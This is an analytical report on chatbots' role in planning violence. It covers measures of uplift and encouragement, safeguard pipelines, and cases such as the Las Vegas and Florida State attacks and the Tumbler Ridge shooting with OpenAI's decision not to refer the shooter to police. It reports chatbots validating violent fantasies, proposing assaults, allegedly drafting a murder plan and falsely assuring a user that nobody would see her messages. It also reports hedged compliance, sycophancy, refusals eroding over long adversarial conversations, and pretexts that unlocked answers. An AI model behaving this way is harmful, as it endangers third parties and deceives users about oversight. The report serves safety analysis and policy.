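# Chatbots, weapons and the planning of violence: evidence, safeguards and developers' duties

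## What counts as help with violence, and how a chatbot comes to give it

Chatbots are programs that hold a written conversation with a person. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write their own replies. People consult them about homework, office work, medical worries and loneliness, and a few have consulted them about plans to attack others. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, counts more than 30 public cases in which an AI system assisted in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The link does not establish that anyone would have lived if the chatbot had refused. Courts and legislatures, as well as the companies,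 now face the questions of how much such help matters and what chatbot makers owe to the people who may get hurt.

Suppose that over one week a man asks a chatbot what kind of firearm suits a beginner, when a nearby community centre is busiest and how newspapers covered past shootings, and then asks for help with a farewell letter to his sister. Hunters ask the first question and parents the second, so a chatbot shouldn't treat either alone as a threat. Together, though, the four messages suggest that he has a weapon and a target in mind, wants attention and doesn't expect to survive. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern, within one long conversation or across several. ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, included a shorter version of this problem in a test of AI models, asking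 where a city's synagogues were and where to find gun shops nearby.

### Information, encouragement and the idea itself

A chatbot can contribute to an attack by supplying information, by encouraging a plan the user already has, or by bringing up violence when the user had not.

Information is the easiest contribution to measure. It is usually measured by uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the same person could find in ordinary public sources in similar time. Repeating a building's published opening hours gives almost no uplift. An answer that gathers scattered facts, fits them to one person's circumstances and corrects their mistakes may give a good deal, so the common objection that "it is all online anyway" needs testing case by case. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point on Tech Against Terrorism's tests of AI models,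 points out that a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

A test of whether a reply gives the user new information misses encouragement, which can strengthen his resolve without telling him anything he didn't know. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a model that withholds technical instructions may still refine the user's reasons for choosing a target, remove a hesitation, or make him feel that someone takes his project seriously, and that these effects add up over a long exchange. The article does not measure these effects.

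*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It uses separate labels for replies that enable violence, replies that only acknowledge the anger behind it, and replies that discourage it by trying to talk the user out of it or pointing to help, whether or not they also refuse. In one log, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot proposed that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. According to the paper's introduction and a chart, chatbots encouraged violence in response to a third of the 82 messages with violent thoughts, but the text of the results gives 17 percent. The lower figure may be a slip, since it is almost the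 same as the rate of discouragement, 16.7 percent. Neither figure describes chatbot users in general, because the study covered only people who reported harm.

The evidence includes fewer cases in which the chatbot itself raises violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports on tests of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Character.AI encouraged attacks in seven cases, and in one it suggested physically assaulting a politician the user disliked. A lawsuit over events in North Carolina alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing, and later drew up a plan for killing him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. OpenAI's general position is that it trains its models to refuse help with planning violence.

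How much blame a chatbot attracts depends partly on which of these things it did. Anthropic's published document on how Claude should behave holds what the model does unasked to a higher standard than what it does on request. It also treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that another person freely commits with the model's help, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house does worse than one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar. By that reasoning, a chatbot that proposes an assault has done something worse than one that answers a question about opening hours, though in both cases a person carries out the attack.

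It also affects what anyone can prove. A researcher can test for uplift by comparing a single reply with what a search engine finds, but needs the surrounding conversation to detect encouragement. To show that a chatbot introduced the idea, an investigator needs the conversation from its beginning and some knowledge of what the user was already saying and reading elsewhere, which chat logs alone cannot provide.

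### The people outside the conversation

A third party is a person who is not using the chatbot but whom its user may hurt, such as a pupil, a husband, a worshipper or a stranger in a shop. Much of the public argument about chatbots and harm has been about users themselves, above all teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations. Such a user may be very vulnerable, but he sees the replies, and the service can show him the number of a crisis line. The chatbot has no way to reach a third party, who has not seen the conversation or accepted any terms of use. Her safety depends on the user changing his mind or on someone else stepping in.

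The two positions also differ in consent. Anthropic lists consent as one factor in how much weight a possible harm should get, and gives the example of a user who wants information that could harm only himself. A third party has not consented. The company draws a comparison with a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect others.

Protecting a third party often means disclosing what a user wrote in private, and companies have treated threats to others differently from self-harm. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that OpenAI did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, but might contact them about an imminent threat to someone else. Therapists have faced this conflict between privacy and protection for decades. A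 legal duty to warn or protect requires reasonable steps to shield someone from a threat by a person one is dealing with. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) includes Ryan Calo's comment to the *New York Times* that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt must warn that person. He wondered whether the same might suit a chatbot used in place of a therapist.

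A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

### How a reply comes about

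A language model writes its reply one fragment at a time, calculating at each step which fragments are likely to come next given the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the latest message. Developers first train it on large collections of writing, then train it further to give answers that people find useful and to refuse certain requests for harmful help. The model uses the same calculation to answer a question about weapons as a question about cooking. It tends to help unless something in the text, or in its training on similar texts, makes a refusal more likely.

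Both tendencies can appear in one answer. Hedged compliance is a reply that opens with a warning or refusal and then gives the harmful content anyway. ASIS International describes a test by the same campaign group in which Microsoft's Copilot said it needed to be careful and then gave detailed advice about a choice of weapon. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot put almost 2,500 single questions to 27 models, and 15 percent of the replies were hedged compliance. Anyone who checked only for words of caution would have counted these replies as safe.

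### The same question from four people

Deciding whether to help or refuse is hardest when the question is ambiguous. Someone who asks which firearm suits a particular purpose may be a hunter preparing for the season, a novelist who wants her detective to sound right, a woman wondering whether a gun would make her safer from a former partner who has threatened her, or an attacker choosing a weapon. Their messages may be identical, and the model cannot check who sent them, so its reply to one is in effect its reply to all four.

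The developer therefore has to ask which reply works best across everyone likely to send that message. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh the educational, creative or practical value of an answer against how likely harm is given the plausible reasons for the request, how severe and reversible it would be, and whether the information is freely available anyway. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one. A refusal delays the hunter by a minute, but it may do the threatened woman much more harm. OpenAI describes a middle course, in which ChatGPT discusses violence for factual or preventive reasons but leaves out operational detail.

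A chatbot cannot check who a user is, so its response depends heavily on the purpose the user states, and an attacker can state any purpose. When Tech Against Terrorism presented the same requests as research instead of as openly harmful, the rate at which models complied rose from 17 to 42 percent. The subject also mattered, with models refusing about 80 percent of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on acquiring firearms. Part of that gap probably exists because far more people have an innocent reason to ask about guns than about bombs. That cannot explain all of it, because models also refused only about a third of questions on improvised chemical weapons, which have no comparable innocent use.

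### Agreement and role-play

Training chatbots to be useful can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user to excess. Developers rely partly on people's judgments of which replies are better, and people tend to like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook and self-image. Across 11 models, replies endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. When given statements describing potentially harmful conduct, such as deception or harm to someone close, the models endorsed the conduct in 47 percent of the replies that took a clear position.

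The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often. This may be the most important result for third parties, because the chatbot is sometimes the only participant in the conversation that could bring them up. However, the quarrels were deliberately minor and the experiment measured intentions, so it cannot show that sycophancy leads anyone to violence.

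*Technological folie à deux*, an article on chatbots and mental health, lists role-play and sycophancy among the chatbot behaviours that can interact with a user's own biases and change the user's beliefs. In role-play, the user asks the chatbot to speak as a character, and to play a villain convincingly it has to talk as a villain would. Anthropic accepts that fiction about crime and cruelty can be valuable, but notes that people also use fiction to disguise requests they could not make openly. Some users stop treating the character as fiction. Role-play is hard to distinguish from what users sincerely mean, even afterwards, and Moore and colleagues revised their automatic labelling many times to try to separate the two.

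### What happens in long conversations

Much safety training uses short examples, each with a single request and reply, but the conversations that cause the most concern run for days or months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical article on chatbots and mental health, argues that risk rarely appears at one tipping point. According to CADE, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short conversations and could weaken in long ones.

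One reason is that warning signs get lost. A threat made on Monday may be hundreds of ordinary messages back by Saturday, or in a separate conversation that is not part of the model's input. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy in which the system keeps short notes on earlier signs of danger for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. With these and other changes, safe replies in the company's own tests of long conversations improved by 16 percent where the danger was to others and by 50 percent where it was suicide or self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the share of replies that are still unsafe is unknown.

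Any help a model has already given stays in the text of the conversation and shapes its later replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested this on three open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's supervision. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for dangerous information about building weapons, and a separate program judged every reply safe or unsafe. All the first replies were safe. After about a dozen messages, counting both sides, the share of safe replies had fallen to between 52 and 61 percent, and after about a hundred to between 36 and 44 percent.

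Over the long runs, the simulated user's messages generally grew milder while the replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history contributed to the decline, because a model that has already given way a little is more likely to do so again. Salmani and Lewis caution that a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful aim. They also used only one weapons request and had no human reviewers check the verdicts, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a large commercial chatbot would do. However, the replies got worse in every model they tried.

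### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, in the model's training or in the service around it. First, the model can refuse, discourage the user or leave out the dangerous part of its reply. Automatic monitoring can then flag, or mark, a conversation or account that may break the rules or signal danger. It often uses a classifier, a program that sorts messages into groups such as "possible threat" and "no threat". Human reviewers can read the flagged material and set aside false positives, which are harmless users or messages marked as dangerous. The company can ban the account and try to stop the same person from opening another. It can also make a referral, which means reporting the user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI says it does this when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

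A safeguard in the reply is the only step certain to take effect before the user gets his answer. A ban ends his access to the chatbot, but he keeps his plan and whatever he has already learned. Only a referral brings in someone who can find him or warn the people he means to attack, but it is also the most intrusive step if the suspicion proves wrong.

Most of this sequence does not apply when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The developer cannot see the conversation, so it has nothing to flag or review, no account to ban and no user to report. The only remaining safeguard is the model's tendency to refuse, which the person running it can alter.

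## Attacks and plots in which a chatbot was used

Police who search an attacker's phone and laptop increasingly find conversations with a chatbot. These records are the firmest evidence that people planning violence consult chatbots. The public sees only what police or prosecutors choose to release, and in several cases they have released the attacker's questions without the chatbot's answers.

### Las Vegas, January 2025

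On New Year's Day 2025 a US Army special forces soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself seconds before the explosion, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported, citing the coroner. PBS reported that seven people nearby had minor injuries, while the police department's final report lists six, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records. In his notes he called the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country, Fortune (2025) reported. Officials said he had not meant to kill anyone else, according to *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used AI* (2025).

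Several days earlier he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, firearms and what he could legally buy along his route. Tom's Hardware reported that he asked at least 17 questions within an hour, and that the ones police displayed were in plain English, with no attempt to trick the model. *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, an article in ASIS International's magazine *Security Management*, adds that he looked for guidance on evading the police.

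Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device, Police1 reported. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

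Both statements could be true. Public information can still make an attacker more capable, and the warnings may have come with usable instructions or only with a summary of state law. Only the chatbot's replies would show which, and the police had not released the full exchange when they announced their findings. The Defense Department later classified the attacker's manifesto, another source of evidence on how far his plans had developed before he used ChatGPT.

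### Florida State University, April 2025

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men in and around the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. One managed the university's dining services and the other worked for a catering company. The gunman also shot and wounded five people, and a sixth was hurt while running away. The attack lasted about three minutes. Prosecutors have charged a 20-year-old student with murder and are seeking the death penalty. His trial will not start before June 2027.

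Court documents show that the accused used ChatGPT extensively in the hours before the shooting. He asked how the media was likely to cover a mass shooting and when the student union was busiest. According to accounts of the chat logs, ChatGPT also advised him on which weapon to choose and, shortly before the first shots, how to operate it. These accounts focus on what ChatGPT answered, so it is largely unclear what, if anything, it refused. OpenAI argues in court that it could not have known what he was planning.

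Some of this help probably made little difference. The guns came from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, so he did not need a chatbot to get one, and any student could see when the union was busy. The advice on operating the weapon may have mattered more, because he apparently asked for it just before using it, and a refusal might have delayed him. His questions about publicity matter because they revealed a motive.

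A grand jury found that he had acted alone, and that neither his schools nor his university had any mental health or behavioural referral identifying him as a threat. People who knew him had seen other signs. He had voiced white supremacist views, and a student political group had removed him. But the chat log may be the clearest advance sign of this particular attack. Much of it dates from the same day, so a reviewer and the police would have had very little time to act.

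### Pirkkala, May 2025

A 16-year-old stabbed three female classmates at a school in Pirkkala, southern Finland, in May 2025. The attacker had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and an operational plan, according to Security Management, which cites an analysis by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT. Neither article cites a court record, describes any refusal by the chatbot or includes a reply from OpenAI, so the evidence is weaker than in the two American cases.

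The attacker in Pirkkala seems to have used a chatbot for writing and planning over a long period. A knife attack needs almost no technical knowledge, but in writing a manifesto an attacker works out a justification for harming the victims. If a chatbot tidied that argument and kept asking what should come next, it may have contributed more to the attack than any information about weapons could have.

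### Other killings and plots

People discussed violent plots with chatbots before ChatGPT was released. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested a man with a crossbow at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to assassinate the Queen with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. A British court later convicted him of treason.

In October 2025 an 18-year-old murdered his mother near their home in Prestatyn, Wales. He had earlier asked the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, about the choice of a weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but answered after he gave an innocent reason for asking.

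Most of the 2026 cases are still before the courts. The February shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, has the fullest public record; OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier. In South Korea, prosecutors charged a woman with murder after two men died of overdoses in Seoul motels, and police alleged she had asked ChatGPT whether mixing alcohol with drugs could kill someone. In April, Florida police arrested a man over the deaths of his roommate and the roommate's friend, both doctoral students at the University of South Florida. Prosecutors said he had asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body before the two disappeared. In August, prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a teenager with murdering his mother and younger brother. Authorities had found he had asked ChatGPT for ideas and fantasy stories about killing his family.

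In these cases, chat logs have so far mattered mainly as evidence of what a suspect was thinking. A refusal policy could have done little about the questions asked in the Seoul case, because a worried drinker who asked the same questions would need an honest answer.

Reports of "AI use" also cover some much looser connections. DW includes the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California in 2025. He had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a dropped cigarette, but neither would have helped anyone start a fire.

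### Counting the cases

The largest public tally is Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker, which covers 30 cases, 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. The organisation includes a case if AI "acted as an operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. This rule appears to exclude attackers who merely had a chatbot on their phones and those who used AI only to make propaganda. The press release does not define the phrase further, so it is unclear from the release whether editing a manifesto qualifies, or how much a chatbot must have contributed before the organisation links a death to it.

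Two attacks with the same death toll would therefore count equally even if one attacker had asked a chatbot for opening hours and the other had received detailed help with a weapon. The number of tools used is more informative because it shows that attackers have not relied on a single badly protected product.

A list of this kind also cannot supply a rate. DW quotes analysts at the publication Militant Wire who saw a notable rise in 2025 in incidents where extremists used AI to plan, research or prepare attacks. Over the same period, many more people of every sort began using chatbots and police learned to look for the logs, so we should expect a rising count whether or not chatbots contribute to violence. If half the adults in a country use chatbots, about half of its attackers would have a chat history even if chatbots had no effect on violence.

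### What former Boko Haram members described

Most of these attackers acted alone. There was much less evidence about organised groups until the summer of 2026, when Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who specialises in technology and terrorism, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. It is about Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, which has split into two rival factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Earlier research had relied largely on what groups left visible online, which is mostly propaganda. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a news report carried by a Maryland security-intelligence centre, Juelich says that getting people to talk took a great deal of trust-building, even after she had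 worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade.

The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described using the chatbots before attacks to identify captured military equipment, solve problems with weapons and improve explosives. They also described using them during operations to adjust tactics, and afterwards to review what had gone wrong. One said that the group had once sent 200 fighters on a mission and lost 60, but had learned with AI's help that 20 fighters were sometimes enough. Another told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

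How the factions organised their use of chatbots may be the more important finding. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session drew about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up units to run the accounts, pay for subscriptions and turn the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up the chain of command. Unlike a lone attacker, a group organised this way keeps its knowledge when one member dies or defects.

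That arrangement also limits the evidence. Many fighters would have heard the chatbot's answers only from a commander, who might credit a plan to AI to give it authority. Fighters also improve with experience, and a former member cannot easily separate what his unit learned from the chatbot from what it learned by losing 60 men. HSToday notes that Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

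Accounts of the study differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places them mainly in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates the use of AI itself from 2023. At least some of the testimony must therefore concern models that developers have since replaced with more capable ones, which may also refuse more requests.

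### Efficiency or transformation

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) make the most careful sceptical case in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, two months before Juelich's study. They accept that terrorists use chatbots and will use them more. But they argue that the tools make some existing activities quicker and cheaper, and that there is little evidence of a larger change.

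They base their argument on what the technology can do, how easily terrorists can get it and what effect it has. A chatbot can speed up research on a target, but terrorists have scouted targets from their laptops for years, and a chatbot's invented facts may mislead them. Designing a new kind of weapon still takes skill that text can't provide. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show a serious operational capability. Access is easy in rich countries but uneven elsewhere, with only 13 percent of people in Chad online in 2025. As for recruitment, people resist persuasion, and terrorist messages have to compete with everyone else's AI-generated content.

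They also point out that while presidents and prime ministers warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction or devastating cyber-attacks, attackers turned to knives and vehicles. Terrorists adopt new communication technology early, they argue, but for the attack itself they prefer whatever is cheap, simple and available. Exaggerating the danger would therefore draw money and attention away from threats that are already killing people.

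Juelich's interviews weaken part of this case. Glazzard and colleagues cite the scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, apparently because they had no operational need for it. Former Boko Haram members, however, describe having such a need and a system for meeting it. Low internet access was also a weak barrier, because a faction in a region bordering Chad needed only a few connected laptops and someone to relay the questions.

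The central claim is better supported. Armed groups repaired captured weapons, sent fewer men and reviewed failed raids before chatbots existed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also predicts that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", but it quotes the Sentinel article, so its support is not wholly independent. In an analysis of Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, Broekaert and Clarke find that AI only moderately worsens the more likely scenarios, such as operational planning, but warn that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects.

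Making an attack more efficient can increase the danger to third parties even when the method is old. A group that can raid a village with a tenth of the fighters it once needed can carry out more raids.

Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, answered the sceptics in the same journal in July. He accepts nearly all their reasoning but uses it to argue the opposite. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt, an open-weight model with its refusals removed, running on a private computer, should suit them very well. Hadley worries more about people who radicalise themselves, often teenagers, than about organised groups. He told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information anyway, and that models change "speed, ease and comprehensiveness".

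His argument about altered models is a forecast. The former Boko Haram members described accounts and paid subscriptions with well-known services, and most of the individual attackers whose chatbots are known used ChatGPT. The documented cases so far mainly involve systems that a company could monitor and control. This pattern may change as open-weight models improve. It may also reflect where investigators can find evidence, because a private model leaves no records with a provider.

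### Whether the attack would have happened anyway

Police files record only what a person did, so they can't by themselves show what a chatbot contributed. That depends on what the same person would have done without it. He might have carried out the same attack after an hour on a search engine, attacked later and less competently, or lost his nerve.

The details of a case can make some of these possibilities more likely than others. The Las Vegas attacker had years of military training, and the man accused in Florida had guns in the family, so neither depended on a chatbot for the basic means. In Prestatyn the weapon was an ordinary household object. These facts suggest that many of the attackers could have done something violent without AI, but they don't show whether the attackers would have harmed the same people on the same day.

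A chatbot's encouragement is harder to judge than the information it provides, because the comparison is with a friend who objected or with no response at all, rather than with a search engine. Emily Klein, an analyst at Moonshot, which works against online extremism, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists. She thinks it can shorten the path to violence by validating grievances a person already has.

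Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way, but he does not necessarily expect attacks to become more frequent or more successful. If he is right, lists of AI-related incidents will keep growing even if the number of victims does not. The total amount of violence would then be a better measure of chatbots' effect, though it also changes for many unrelated reasons.

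### The cases that never come to light

Investigators usually discover a chatbot's role after an arrest or a death, because that is when they get access to the conversations. The known cases therefore overstate the role of chatbots in some ways and understate it in others.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot alarming questions about weapons and targets, and ten of them later attack someone. Case reports will describe those ten. A reader who sees only those reports may conclude that such questions usually lead to violence, even though the other 9,990 people harmed nobody. Some of them were novelists or frightened relatives. Others may have intended violence and then given up, perhaps because the chatbot refused to help or talked them out of it. When a chatbot discourages someone from an attack, there is no crime and no police file, so the public record will contain a safeguard's failures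 but almost none of its successes.

Other omissions make the problem look smaller than it is. An attacker may delete his chatbot conversations or die leaving a phone that nobody can unlock, and police who already have enough evidence for a conviction may never look for the conversations. DW notes that security agencies often do not release details of how a suspect used AI. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator, since they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge.

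Juelich avoided one form of this bias by interviewing former members of Boko Haram instead of starting from crimes in which police had already found a chatbot. Her sample has its own bias, towards people who left the group, survived and agreed to talk. Nobody has managed a similar study of lone attackers. Chatbot companies hold the conversations but usually do not learn which users went on to hurt someone, while the police know who attacked but see only the conversations they seize. Estimating how often dangerous conversations lead to violence would require combining the two sets of records, including those of the many users who never attacked anyone.

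## The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school before killing herself, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported. The public has since learned some of what the company behind the chatbot she used noticed, what its staff argued about and what it decided months before the shootings. In most other cases the public has seen little beyond the attacker's questions to a chatbot.

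OpenAI confirms that its systems flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, that it considered telling the police but decided against it, and that she opened a second account after it banned her. The content of her conversations is less certain. Accounts of them come from articles in Mother Jones, an American magazine that did not name its sources, and from legal complaints filed against OpenAI by survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia. The company disputes the complaints' account of the conversations and of its reasons for not telling the police, and no court has ruled on either point.

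### The first account

*'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) describes the earliest reported conversation, from spring 2025, drawing on complaints that became public almost in full on 8 December. The shooter told ChatGPT that she had thoughts of carrying out a mass-casualty attack. ChatGPT allegedly replied that violent thoughts are more common than people realise among those who don't intend to act on them. That might have been a decent answer to someone frightened by her thoughts, but she wrote back that she was not frightened, enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. The next morning, according to the complaint, ChatGPT described fantasies about terrorism and mass destruction as valid.

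Johnson reports other exchanges without dates. In one, the shooter said she had access to guns, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that she had moved from fantasy to preparation, and that this was dangerous. In others, she discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall or a high-rise building in the neighbouring province, and wrote that she was going to attack the mall. When she asked what would stop her, ChatGPT allegedly assured her that it would not turn her in and that nobody would know what she told it.

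The second half of that assurance was false. A chatbot may have no means of phoning the police, but OpenAI's software was scanning conversations and its staff could read what the software flagged. The alleged reply about preparation is odd because it expressed the same judgement that a human reviewer would need to make, yet the conversation continued.

In June 2025 she wrote scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Detected Canada Mass Shooting Plot in Advance*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's original report. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and the company later told AP that it had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The complaints give the label as "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*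 (2026). An automatic label shows which category a program matched, so neither phrase proves that she had a plan. The flag brought her conversations to human reviewers, so the monitoring had worked up to that point.

### The decision not to tell the police

*Suspect in Tumbler Ridge school shooting described violent scenarios to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that several employees feared the messages could be a precursor to real violence and encouraged company leaders to contact the authorities. Staff debated the case until leaders decided it did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm (Mother Jones, 2026). The complaints allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company rejected the recommendation twice (*Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's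 Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI agrees that it considered a referral, but says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning".

The rule required both credibility and imminence. The attack came eight months later, so in June 2025 it was probably not imminent in any ordinary sense. Reviewers could have believed everything she wrote and still concluded that the rule gave them no grounds to call the police. Such a test suits a user who says he is leaving the house with a gun, but it works badly for someone who moves towards violence over most of a year. OpenAI's wording has varied. In a February statement quoted by The Post Millennial, the company said it had not identified "credible or imminent planning", which would mean that reviewers found neither. Its letter to Canadian officials used "and", which leaves open the possibility that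 they found one of the two.

How much the reviewers knew depends on when the conversation about the mall took place. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026), a summary of the first Mother Jones article, says OpenAI closed the account because she had asked for advice on mass-killing scenarios at a famous real mall. The exchange in the complaint probably dates from the same weeks. If so, the reviewers could have read a named target and a stated intention, and perhaps a claim to have guns. If it came later, on the second account, they had a series of violent scenarios from someone who might have been writing fiction. The complete logs should show when the exchange took place, but the court had not released them when it unsealed the complaints.

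A serious argument in OpenAI's favour is that current technology cannot reliably tell a crime writer from a real plotter by single messages. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, attributes this view to Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford. The argument helps OpenAI less in this case, because the shooter had written over several days and people as well as software had looked at the pattern.

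On 26 February, OpenAI said it had made changes that would have sent the content to the police, according to *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). By its own account, then, OpenAI had enough information in June for a referral, but its old rule prevented one. This is easier to say in hindsight. A looser rule would also have reported users who were never going to hurt anyone, and one case is not enough to estimate how many.

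The two sides also dispute who made the decision and why. Plaintiffs in thirty complaints filed in September accuse executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). They attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. In a December court filing, OpenAI also denied that its chief executive, Sam Altman, took part and that it meant to protect its valuation, its image or a stock market listing. These denials do not identify who made the decision.

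The allegation about motive is hard to assess from outside, and the facts can be explained without it. Someone applying the "credible and imminent" standard strictly would have reached the same decision without considering publicity. But a company could choose a strict threshold partly to avoid a reputation for reporting its customers, and its reviewers could apply that threshold without knowing the reason for it.

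A referral in June would have reached the police eight months before the shooting. Officers could have visited her, asked about guns in the house and spoken to her mother. They might have known things about the household that the company's staff in San Francisco could not. They might also have found no crime and closed the file, since she had not yet done anything.

A direct warning to the people in danger would have been much less useful. The targets she is reported to have discussed were in another province, while the people she killed were her family and people at the local school. OpenAI states in its filing that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. This supports the argument that the company could not have warned the victims, but it is a weak argument against telling the police, because officers would have gone to see the user and would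 not have needed to guess the target.

### The ban and the second account

OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, the strongest step it could take without telling anyone outside the company. The ban showed her that somebody had noticed. Nothing suggests that her parents, her school or the police learned of it, so it gave them no reason to watch her more closely.

She then opened a second account. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the account evaded detection and that OpenAI found it only after the police had publicly named her. The company could evidently connect the two accounts once it had her name. Whether it could have done so in the summer of 2025 depends on what she entered when she signed up, which is not public. A new email address and a false name might have defeated a simple check.

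The failure to spot her return probably did more harm than the ban did good. The reviewers knew about the scenarios from June but did not know she was back, and the model on her new account presumably had no record of the old one. A question about a weapon is much more worrying from someone banned a few weeks earlier over scenarios of gun violence than from a new customer, which she appeared to be. OpenAI later told Canadian officials that it was improving its detection of people who repeatedly break its rules.

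Acting differently at this point would also have had the fewest drawbacks. Keeping a banned user out doesn't raise the privacy concerns that a referral does, and the company had already decided that she should not be using the service.

### What ChatGPT reportedly wrote after the ban

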